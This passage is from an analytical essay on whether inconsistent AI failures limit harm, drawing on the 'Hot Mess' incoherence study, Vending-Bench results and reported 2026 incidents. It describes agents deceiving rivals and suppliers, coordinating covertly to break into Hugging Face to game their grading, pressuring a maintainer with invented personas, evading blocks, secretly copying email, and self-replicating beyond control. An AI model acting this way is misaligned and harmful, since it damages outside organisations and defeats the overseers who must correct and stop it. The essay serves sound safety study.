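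The formula covers only one common type of tipping point, in which a stable state and an unstable one meet and disappear. The pressure has to change slowly compared with how fast the system responds, go only a little past the threshold, and rise and fall in a smooth arch. Random disturbances also have to be small, since larger ones can tip a system that never reaches the threshold. Ritchie and colleagues present the monsoon figures as an illustration, not a guide to policy.

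The formula is even harder to use in practice because it requires knowing where the threshold is, and nobody knows that for most hosts, including human civilisation. Ritchie and colleagues explain how to estimate d from a system's ordinary fluctuations, but their method also requires the threshold's position.

### Many failures at once

Repair depends on how many parts of the host fail together. Suppose 100 towns each have a water pump with a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, and they share five spare pumps. If the pumps fail independently, an average of one fails each year, and more than five fail in about one year in 1,900.

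Now suppose every pump contains the same faulty part, so that all 100 fail together in one year out of 100. The average is still one failure a year, and each town's pump is as likely to fail as before. But the towns now run out of spares about 19 times as often, and when they do, 95 towns have no water. A record of ordinary years would not reveal the difference, so someone would have to check what the pumps have in common.

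### What to measure

The table lists the conditions that together decide whether a process reaches its limit before it does irreversible harm. A fast-growing process may do little damage if its limit is low, and a slow one may do permanent damage if the host can't replace what it loses. The conditions can also change as the process grows, so one early measurement isn't enough to predict the outcome.

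| Condition | The limit tends to come first if | Irreversible harm tends to come first if | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed against delay | The feedback acts within about half a doubling time | The harm doubles many times before the feedback acts, or continues long after its peak, as in epidemic overshoot | The doubling time, the delay, and the share of the feedback that acts at once |
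| Height of the limit | Growth stops well below the level that the host can survive | The limit is higher than that level, as in many fatal tumours | The size at which growth would stop, the smallest harm that nobody can repair, and how long the host can stay past a threshold |
| Replenished resources | The host replaces what the process uses | The process destroys the host's ability to recover, as reindeer did by stripping slow-growing lichen | Yearly loss and yearly regrowth |
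| Access to new hosts | The process ends with its first host | It spreads before that host fails, or survives in a reservoir | The average number of new hosts reached from each host, and how long the process survives outside them |
| Adaptation | The host's defences improve faster than the process does | Selection favours forms that spread faster or escape control | Changes in growth rate over time, and whether the forms that survive control are harder to stop |
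| Simultaneous failure | Parts of the host fail separately, and the others can help with repairs | Many parts share a weakness and fail together | Shared components and suppliers, the largest number of parts that could fail at once, and the number that people can repair in time |

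## Whether incoherence keeps AI failures small

The reassuring view is right only if AI models fail inconsistently and the inconsistency limits the damage. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues measured how inconsistent models' errors are. The second condition is harder to test, but simulations in which an AI agent runs a small business for months provide some evidence.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

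Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all of the error comes from variance.

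The coding tests are the simplest example. The model writes a program, and each automatic check scores it 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. If the model passes a check in 80 of 100 attempts, its average score is 0.8, which is 0.2 short of perfect, so bias² is 0.04. The 80 passes are each 0.2 away from the average and the 20 fails are each 0.8 away, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.16. The total error is 0.20, and error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.20, or 80 per cent.

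The table applies the same arithmetic to four imaginary models that each face ten checks.

| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always passes eight checks and always fails two | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| B passes each check 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| C passes each check 99% of the time | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |
| D passes each check 10% of the time | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |

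A and B fail equally often, but only A's failures are predictable. C is by far the most reliable of the four and has the highest error-incoherence. D fails nearly all the time, and its error-incoherence is low. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a different formula, but other ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

### Longer reasoning

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks came from GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing bugs in real software) and a set of questions about AI safety. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. In some tests they asked the models for the probability of each option, so that an unsure model could give the same cautious answer every time instead of guessing.

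Errors were more inconsistent on questions that models reasoned about for longer. One reader objected online that this is obvious, since harder tasks lead to more mistakes. But a model that can't do a task at all may make the same mistake every time, like D in the table, which would lower its error-incoherence.

Difficulty could still have affected the result, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting them into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The answers with more reasoning were much more inconsistent, although about as many were correct. The researchers found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they compared attempts with more actions to those with fewer.

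This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model that gets confused early may both take longer and give more scattered answers. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. This also suggests that length alone is not the cause. They think a larger budget may help a model find and correct its mistakes.

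On a safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it was among the most variable. Such inconsistency is not very comforting, because if a model resisted being switched off half the time, at random, it would have a 99.9 per cent chance of resisting at least once in ten attempts.

### Larger models

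Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that that paper's summary emphasises the exceptions, because larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. Hägele and colleagues now call the relationship between size and incoherence "inconsistent" in their summary. That seems fair, and it means we can't tell from these results whether the errors of much larger models will be more or less scattered.

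They also ran an experiment with a known goal, training small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface by taking many short steps. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so the models learned where the bottom was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

According to the critique, the small models missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether a superintelligent AI would have the wrong goal. A reader who defended the paper thought the experiment was still evidence that models learn the right target before they become good at pursuing it. The experiment is weak evidence either way, because its largest model had about five million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared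 with 32 billion in the largest Qwen3 model tested in the paper.

The paper also reprints a survey that Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023. Four people compiled 60 entries, covering animals, well-known humans, organisations and AI models. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, meaning how well their behaviour fitted a single consistent goal. Within each category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence and may have understood the question in different ways.

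Even if they were right, incoherence in this sense doesn't make something harmless. One reader of the critique accepted that a human may be less coherent than a nematode worm, but pointed out that orcas would be much safer living next to the worm than next to the human. Suppose what a system achieves is its ability multiplied by the share of its effort that works towards the same end. A system with an ability of 10 and a share of 80 per cent achieves 8, while one with an ability of 100 and a share of 30 per cent achieves 30.

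Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025 and presented the paper at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026. We can't infer much about current models from the results until someone repeats the tests on later ones.

### From inconsistent to limited

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much harm a model does. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which almost never makes a mistake even though its error-incoherence is at least 99.9 per cent. The critic asks why such a high score should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue goals that conflict with ours.

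The total error doesn't measure harm either. A wrong answer on a quiz and a wrong instruction to a chemical plant can count equally, because the formula includes how far an answer is from the target but not the damage the mistake causes.

The measure also compares separate attempts, so it can't show whether a model is consistent within one attempt. Suppose ten copies of an agent have to tidy a company's files, and each wrongly picks a different folder and deletes all of it. The errors are almost entirely inconsistent across the ten copies, even though each copy carried out its own mistake to the end.

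One of the paper's defenders argued that a system like this would be unstable, because a model that loses enough information to choose a different goal in each attempt will probably also forget what it was doing the day before, and achieve little. That may be true of some systems, but an agent's record of its earlier messages can keep it on the wrong course for a long time.

The researchers accepted part of the criticism. One replied under the critique that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would describe the measure better. They had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether its errors within a single attempt resemble one another. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety, especially for superintelligence. The team later revised the paper and the post.

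The first version of their post already said that "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI". The paper gives no argument that failures will be "limited" because they are "incoherent".

Another online critic thinks the measure combines at least three kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of something it read earlier, or fail to look for a danger before it acts. It may also take the danger into account and act anyway, because its training gave it the wrong priorities. The critic expects only the first kind to become more common as a task goes on. If so, an agent that loses track might gradually become ineffective, but an agent that doesn't check for danger could do great harm in its first minute. The critic suggested testing whether repeating the forgotten information just before the agent's decision prevents the failure, but reported no results.

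### Errors that add up

Hägele and colleagues give a reason to expect inconsistent errors to grow during a task. Variance usually accumulates from step to step unless something corrects it.

Suppose each action pushes a machine one unit off course, randomly left or right. The pushes partly cancel, as they did for the copies with no shared goal, so the machine is typically about 10 units off course after 100 actions and about 100 units off after 10,000. If each action instead pushes it a tenth of a unit to the left, it is also 10 units off after 100 actions, but 1,000 units off after 10,000. If damage becomes irreversible at 50 units, the consistent error reaches that point after 500 actions and the random one after roughly 2,500. Inconsistency delays the damage in this example, but the random drift keeps growing.

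Averaging several answers can reduce variance if an answer can be changed before anyone acts on it. For model B in the table, averaging 16 independent answers would cut the variance from 0.16 to 0.01 and leave bias² at 0.04. The total error would fall from 0.20 to 0.05, and error-incoherence from 80 to 20 per cent.

Hägele and colleagues tested averaging on o4-mini with groups of up to 32 answers. They say averaging is impractical for most actions in the world, because an agent often can't undo them.

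### Agents that lost the thread

Inconsistent errors could still limit harm if they eventually made an agent stop working. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested how long agents could keep a simulated vending-machine business going. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each task is easy, but the agent had to keep doing them for up to 2,000 messages. A run ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

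The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory over five runs. A person who did the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its last sale after 102 days, o3-mini after 86 and Claude 3.5 Haiku after 8.

The failures usually began with a small misunderstanding. For example, a supplier would give a delivery date, and the agent would try to fill the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. A person would have checked again later, but the agents often looked for a problem that didn't exist. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then wrote to the FBI to report the $2 fee as a financial crime. In another, o3-mini described the tools it meant to use instead of using them, and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages.

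The results don't fit the idea that the agents failed because they ran out of memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its memory would have filled. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. Because the cause of the breakdowns is unknown, it is hard to say whether they would happen in better models.

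### Whether a breakdown limits harm

These results give the reassuring view some support. Most of the agents stopped doing business well before the test ended, without anyone intervening. An agent trying to gather money for a harmful plan would probably have failed too.

But an agent that stops doing useful work can still do harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku paid $272.50 for an order and checked for it only once, before it arrived. It then emailed the supplier every day, demanding its money back and threatening legal action. The deadline in its demands shrank from 30 days to one second, and the sum eventually rose to more than $30,000, long after the goods had arrived. The breakdown itself would have harmed a real supplier. The emails continued until the daily fee had used up the agent's money.

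This single, consistent mistake lasted for more than 70 simulated days. Error-incoherence would be high if other runs of the same model went wrong in different ways. As in the example of the deleted folders, inconsistency between attempts doesn't stop one attempt from pursuing the wrong thing for a long time.

Some agents also started again after appearing to have stopped for good. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed and did little for more than 800 messages. Then it inferred from the date on an old email that its order had arrived, and it began selling again.

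Hunger increases with the size of a herd, but the breakdowns in this test seemed to depend on chance misunderstandings and on how long the agent had been running. There is no sign that doing more damage would have brought them on sooner. Breakdowns like these might stop a plan that takes a year, but they would do little to stop an agent from causing a disaster on its first day.

### Agents that keep going

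Later agents have kept the business going for longer. In *Vending-Bench 2*, agents run the machine for a full simulated year and deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to TechFeed, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 ranked first with an average final balance of $11,182 over five runs. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

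| | First version (February 2025) | Second version (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a run | Up to 2,000 messages | One simulated year, 3,000 to 6,000 messages |
| Best average result | $2,218 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | $11,182 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Human comparison | $844, from one attempt | About $63,000, an estimate |
| What the score counts | Cash and unsold stock | Money only |

The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the rules and the length of the test changed. An average over five runs could also hide a run that broke down early. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of agents that run vending machines, notes that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Still, an agent that regularly stopped selling after a few weeks would be unlikely to earn more than $10,000 in a year.

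Progress has not been steady. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, tested in May, did much worse than earlier Claude Opus and Sonnet models. Even Opus 5 earned less than a fifth of what Andon Labs thinks a skilled person could, so current agents are still far from running the business well.

The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has also risen quickly. In 2025, METR found that the length they complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. In May 2026, it estimated this length at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview. That increase of four doublings would have taken more than two years at the earlier pace.

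The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, so it can't establish an exact trend. The tasks have a clear measure of success, which many real jobs lack. An agent that succeeds half the time is also far from reliable. In METR's 2025 results, the leading model had a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of about an hour, but reached 80 per cent only on tasks of about 15 minutes.

With those cautions, the two kinds of test support the same conclusion. In early 2025, someone could reasonably have expected an agent to lose track of its task within weeks of simulated work. That expectation is now a poor basis for predicting when an agent will stop, and it becomes poorer as developers work to make agents more dependable over long tasks. The limit that lichen places on a reindeer population is different, because nobody is trying to remove it.

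### Consistent pursuit of a badly chosen goal

As agents have become better at keeping a business going, they have begun to misbehave in a different way. Andon Labs also runs an Arena version of the test, in which several agents compete and can email, trade with and pay one another. In a July 2026 round, according to TechFeed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400 and Claude Opus 5 second with about $7,000. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

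Andon Labs found deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in several earlier Claude models but not in Opus 4.8, although Opus 4.8 still took part in some price-fixing. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes the next model tested as a step back towards the earlier ones. Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less, but one model is not enough to show that honesty and profit conflict in this test.

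These agents were told to make as much money as they could, and some pursued that goal in ways a real business owner might well have forbidden. This is much closer to coherent misalignment than the emails to the FBI were, and the reassuring view doesn't cover coherent misalignment. Hägele and colleagues similarly worry that if training rewards the wrong target, consistent pursuit of that target will come to account for most of a model's errors as the other kinds shrink.

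## What ended recorded episodes of AI misbehaviour

The agents in Vending-Bench could ruin only a simulated business. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems also misbehaved on real websites and computer networks, and there are records of how several of those episodes ended.

An episode can end because the system runs out of something it needs, makes an error that stops it, or reaches a stop its operators scheduled, such as the end of a test. It can also end through outside intervention.

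### Personas that spread through their users

In spring 2025, many ChatGPT users began to report that they had "awakened" a conscious being in the chatbot. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts and repeatedly found that the chatbot had taken on a lasting persona that talked about spirals, recursion and its own awareness. Lopez called these "spiral personas". Many users dropped their old interests and posted almost entirely on their persona's behalf.

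The personas spread as text, and the process depended on people's time and attention. Users posted "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. They also made "spores", files that let a particular persona continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half of them worked.

Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. The vast majority began with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and she suspected that an update on 27 March had caused the increase. The effects ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. She judged most of the personas harmful, mainly because they reinforced false beliefs. But she found these cases by searching for them, so we can't tell from them what share of users were harmed.

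Of the well-documented episodes, this one comes closest to incoherent misbehaviour. The personas had common themes and often encouraged users to create more personas, but Lopez couldn't tell whether they shared a coherent ideology, and there is no sign of an overall plan. A single persona could still keep its user busy with one project for months.

Nobody seems to have carefully measured how the episode ended. Someone who tracked individual cases found in December 2025 that only about half were still active. The moderator of a Reddit forum on AI risk had the impression that such posts were arriving at a third to a half of the earlier rate.

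Outside intervention probably caused part of the decline. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025 and withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, and forum moderators removed many posts. Exhaustion may also have contributed, if users lost interest or few susceptible people were left. We can't separate these causes without a comparison group that kept the old model. The seeds and spores that users posted may still be online, and Lopez notes that users and personas wrote many of their manifestos to influence the training of later models.

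### Whether distinct strains appeared

*Persona Parasitology*, an essay from February 2026, applies the biology of parasites to these personas. It treats the pattern of text as the parasite and the persona as a symptom, so a sincerely kind persona could still belong to a pattern that harms people. The trade-off between harm and spread implies that a pattern that needs a long relationship with its user should become milder, while one that spreads through the training data of later models can do more harm and still spread, because the user only has to upload the text once.

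The essay predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, some suited to long relationships and others to rapid spread, each with its own websites and audience. If the personas still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong natural selection. If single personas combined several ways of spreading, that would count against the comparison with parasites.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a survey that tests the prediction. The informal reports describe a decline and don't mention a split into strains. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the essay said strains would take longer to emerge if the phenomenon stayed small. If a generation takes two weeks, there are only 26 in a year.

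The parasite in the essay is text, which people and chatbots change as they pass it on. One critic objected that AI models don't evolve by natural selection, since companies design them by training and copy them without errors. That is true, but it doesn't apply to the text. The essay lists more serious differences from biology: chatbots can improve a text deliberately, patterns can mix freely, and companies replace models within months. OpenAI could withdraw the model in which most spiral personas began, whereas nobody could have stopped the canine tumour by removing all the world's dogs.

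### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside investigators study the episode, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

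OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises and intended each agent to work alone. The people who wrote the exercises estimate that 30 to 40 per cent can't be solved by the permitted route. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how OpenAI would score their work.

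On 11 July, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent within hours, after one of them showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI caused part of the growth by starting more agents on 10 and 11 July.

This episode is poor evidence about incoherent misbehaviour, because the agents shared an aim and divided the work. One coordinator, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, which is the opposite of what Nagy's cheating tumour cells do. The agents also impersonated one another and had conflicts, but the conflicts did not break up the group, and the agents developed rules for sharing equipment and a way to sign messages.

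Hundreds of copies also acted on the same false belief. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers to their exercises, but they believed that an automatic grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI used no such grader, so the copies could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Errors tend to cancel out across copies only when they are unrelated, and this one was shared.

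### How the break-in ended

OpenAI's agents had been using an earlier message board in the same software store since May. According to OpenAI, agents sent so much traffic to the store that it stopped working on 4 July. This is the clearest case of limiting feedback in these episodes, because the agents' own activity disabled something they relied on.

The outage set off an alert. OpenAI took the damaged store offline, switched to a new one without the old messages, and resumed its tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built another message board. The limit had stopped the agents for a few days, until OpenAI replaced the store they had broken.

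The attack on Hugging Face began to fade at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, because the agents had not mentioned a shared budget that was about to run out. OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack, so the stop was probably not a response to it. Activity also fell because the break-in had produced little that helped the agents cheat. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, and some of them waited for their access to return.

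OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network on 19 July. The same day, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of the software store. These leftovers let the misbehaviour resume after the agents that began it had stopped. OpenAI halted the tests on 20 July. It reported shutting down the whole family of models by 23 July, but found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

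People had missed earlier chances to stop the process. On 27 June, 23 days before the shutdown, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an earlier group of agents that was using the message board, but the staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

The agents ran commands on 41 parts of Hugging Face's data-processing system and downloaded four private collections of code. A company can't make copied data private again by changing its keys and rebuilding its servers. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected their systems or websites in this or other episodes.

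Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of about 1,300 very long records. They warn that it made errors, some of which they may have missed. This casts more doubt on their account of the agents' motives than on the dates when people shut things down.

### Tests connected to the open internet

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026 using seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

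Most of the actions came from a single agent. It tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The ten runs were therefore not independent, and stopping one agent did not end its influence.

The activity went on for about three days, until unusual network traffic set off an alert on 28 July. AISI stopped every run within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being careful. The agent kept trying to complete its assigned exercise, so this episode is also poor evidence about incoherence. A mistake in the instructions had made the exercise seem impossible in some runs, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

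Anthropic found three similar incidents when it reviewed its past tests. In one, a Claude model published a harmful software package on a public registry. The package ran on 15 systems before the registry's automated defences removed it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Anthropic Research Model Reportedly Scanned 9,000 Targets and Compromised Real Company's Application* (2026). Sophos adds that the package was available for about an hour and that one of the 15 systems was a security company's scanner, which installs packages to examine them.

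Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model believed every system it could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other, and the test had an internet connection it should not have had. One company became a target because its name matched a fictional name in the exercise. The model's mistake about where it was didn't stop it, and it did harm by working consistently on the exercise.

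An automated outside intervention stopped the package, but the test runs probably ended on schedule. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* dates the incidents to between April and July. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day, so some of the incidents may have gone unnoticed for weeks or months.

### Cases disclosed since October 2026

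Stopping an AI agent can't take back a false tip it has already sent to the police. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent the Philadelphia police such a tip about a murder and had submitted a federal form against instructions (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*).

On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a second-hand account in Russian, reports that the company Trajectory Labs had deliberately given them an impossible task and told them never to stop. In one three-hour period, Epoch AI recorded 36,411 requests to a test address it had set up. When people blocked the agents' direct access, some agents tried other routes. These agents had a shared, assigned aim too, so the case is weak evidence about incoherent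 systems. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had lost its working memory in a reset and then written small programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agent never ran the programs or sent any email. OpenAI suspected that training the model to resist malicious instructions had caused the behaviour. If nobody intervened, this is the best example on record of AI misbehaviour that stopped by itself before doing harm.

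### Small agents that could copy themselves

None of the agents in these tests is known to have set up copies that kept running outside its operators' control. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 post by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, considers how agents like OpenClaw could do so. OpenClaw is a free program that lets a language model act through software tools. About 50 kilobytes of text define such an agent's character and instructions, while the model runs on another company's computers. To reproduce, the agent would only have to copy its text to another server and start the program there.

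The agent, including its notes and history, might take up one megabyte, while a large model takes up about a terabyte. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the agent's files would upload in about one second and the model in about nine days.

Such an agent would need server space, access to a model and eventually money. Hosting companies could shut down its servers, model providers could refuse its requests and payment firms could cut off its funds. Whether the agents multiplied would depend on how fast people stopped them. If each agent makes one successful copy every five days on average and people stop it after an average of ten days, it leaves two successors and the number of agents grows. If people stop it after an average of four days, it leaves 0.8 successors and the agents eventually die out.

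Limited income would also cap the agents' numbers, but a stable population could keep running scams for years. According to the post, they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It compares them to computer viruses and mentions Emotet, a malicious program. Police from eight countries seized Emotet's servers in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year.

### What kind of ending was most common

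The table classifies the actual episodes, leaving out the hypothetical agents.

| Episode | Steady or shared aim | Main ending | Sign of self-limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral personas | Common themes but no known plan | Unclear, though OpenAI withdrew the main model | Users may have lost interest |
| OpenAI's earlier message board | Yes | Exhaustion, then outside intervention | The agents' traffic caused the outage |
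| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | An unexplained stop, then outside intervention | Agents found little that helped them cheat |
| AISI's tests | Yes | Outside intervention | None reported |
| Anthropic model's package | Yes | Outside intervention | None reported |
| False police tip | Unclear | The agent completed the act | None reported |
| Probing of Epoch AI | Yes, as assigned | Unclear | None reported |
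| Email-copying programs | Unclear | The agent never ran them | Possibly the whole ending |

Outside intervention was the most common ending, and only one episode clearly ended through exhaustion. But most of these systems pursued an aim consistently, even when their methods broke the rules. The reassuring view is about systems without a consistent aim. The table includes very few of those, so it provides little evidence for or against that view.

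### Episodes missing from the record

People are much more likely to record an episode if it grows, sets off an alarm or harms someone. An agent that begins something harmful and loses track of what it was doing after two minutes may leave no trace that anyone reads, so the record underrepresents harmful processes that stop themselves. It also leaves out any that are still running undetected.

Records of AI misbehaviour can miss both episodes that ended by themselves and episodes that are still running. Suppose 1,000 episodes occur. In 900 of them the misbehaviour stops by itself, and people notice and record nine of these. Another 90 grow until someone stops them, and all 90 are recorded. The last ten continue undetected. The record then contains 99 episodes, of which people stopped 91 per cent and none is still running. Of all 1,000 episodes, 90 per cent ended by themselves and 1 per cent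 are still running.

Anthropic's review shows that finding misbehaviour can depend on someone looking for it. The company found its three incidents among more than 141,000 test runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). It started looking only after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, according to SecurityWeek's *Prompted by OpenAI Disclosure, Anthropic Finds Its Own Models Hacked 3 Organizations*. Anthropic's rate was about one run in 47,000, and AISI's was about one in 12. The tests and definitions differed too much for either figure to show how often AI agents misbehave in ordinary use.

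In October 2026, three US agencies published a definition of a "control incident", which covers significant actions by an agent that break its limits without anyone telling it to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that no common international record of such failures and near misses exists yet. To measure how often these episodes stop by themselves, the record would have to include harmless ones, perhaps found by checking a random sample of runs in which nobody noticed anything wrong.

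### How current AI systems compare with the conditions

Even without a complete record, we can check AI against the conditions that decide whether a process does its damage before a limit stops it, although some of the answers are guesses.

The Hugging Face message board had 76 participants after six hours and about 1,200 after five days, so the number doubled about once a day. OpenAI took eight days to notice suspicious activity after the break-in on 11 July, which would have been long enough for 256-fold growth at that rate. Actual growth was far smaller, because there were a limited number of agents to recruit and many of them stopped on 12 July.

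Some defences were much faster. The software registry removed the harmful package after about an hour, by which time it had reached 15 systems. At that rate, it would have reached about 2,880 in eight days. Automatic defences can therefore limit harm far better than a later investigation, at least against attacks they are able to detect.

**Copying.** Companies can start thousands of copies of a model at once, and in two of these episodes later agents used what earlier ones had left behind. People also carried spiral personas from one model to another. But in the Hugging Face episode the number of agents grew because OpenAI started more of them. The claim that agents could soon spread and support themselves without such help is only an inference.

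Agents overloaded OpenAI's software store, and OpenAI supplied another. Companies also pay for new runs when old ones finish, so one agent using up its budget does little to limit the total computing power that agents use. But agents' dependence on companies for computing power also gives people a way to stop them. On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training and use of the main model involved in the break-in. This would work less well against agents that earned their own money or used models that anyone can download and run.

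OpenAI's list of more than 100 notified organisations shows that misbehaving agents can reach many separate hosts. None of these organisations is known to have collapsed, and Hugging Face expelled the intruding agents before OpenAI knew about them. This supports the argument that a society of many separate organisations can contain local damage. Nobody has seen how well such a society would cope if many important organisations needed repairs at once.

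**Shared weaknesses.** Hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted on the same mistaken belief, and over 90 per cent of those active at the height of the attack joined in. Companies also share weaknesses. The testing firm Irregular was Anthropic's partner in the tests that went wrong, and Tom's Guide reports that Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular for a similar break-in by one of Meta's models. Agents in the OpenAI, AISI and Trajectory Labs tests also faced tasks that were, or seemed, impossible to complete by permitted means.

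Most of the 2026 incidents arose during tests, often with safeguards switched off, so they don't show how likely shared failures are in ordinary use. The spiral personas are closer to ordinary use. If Lopez is right about their origin, a single update to ChatGPT set off most of the cases, among people who had little else in common.
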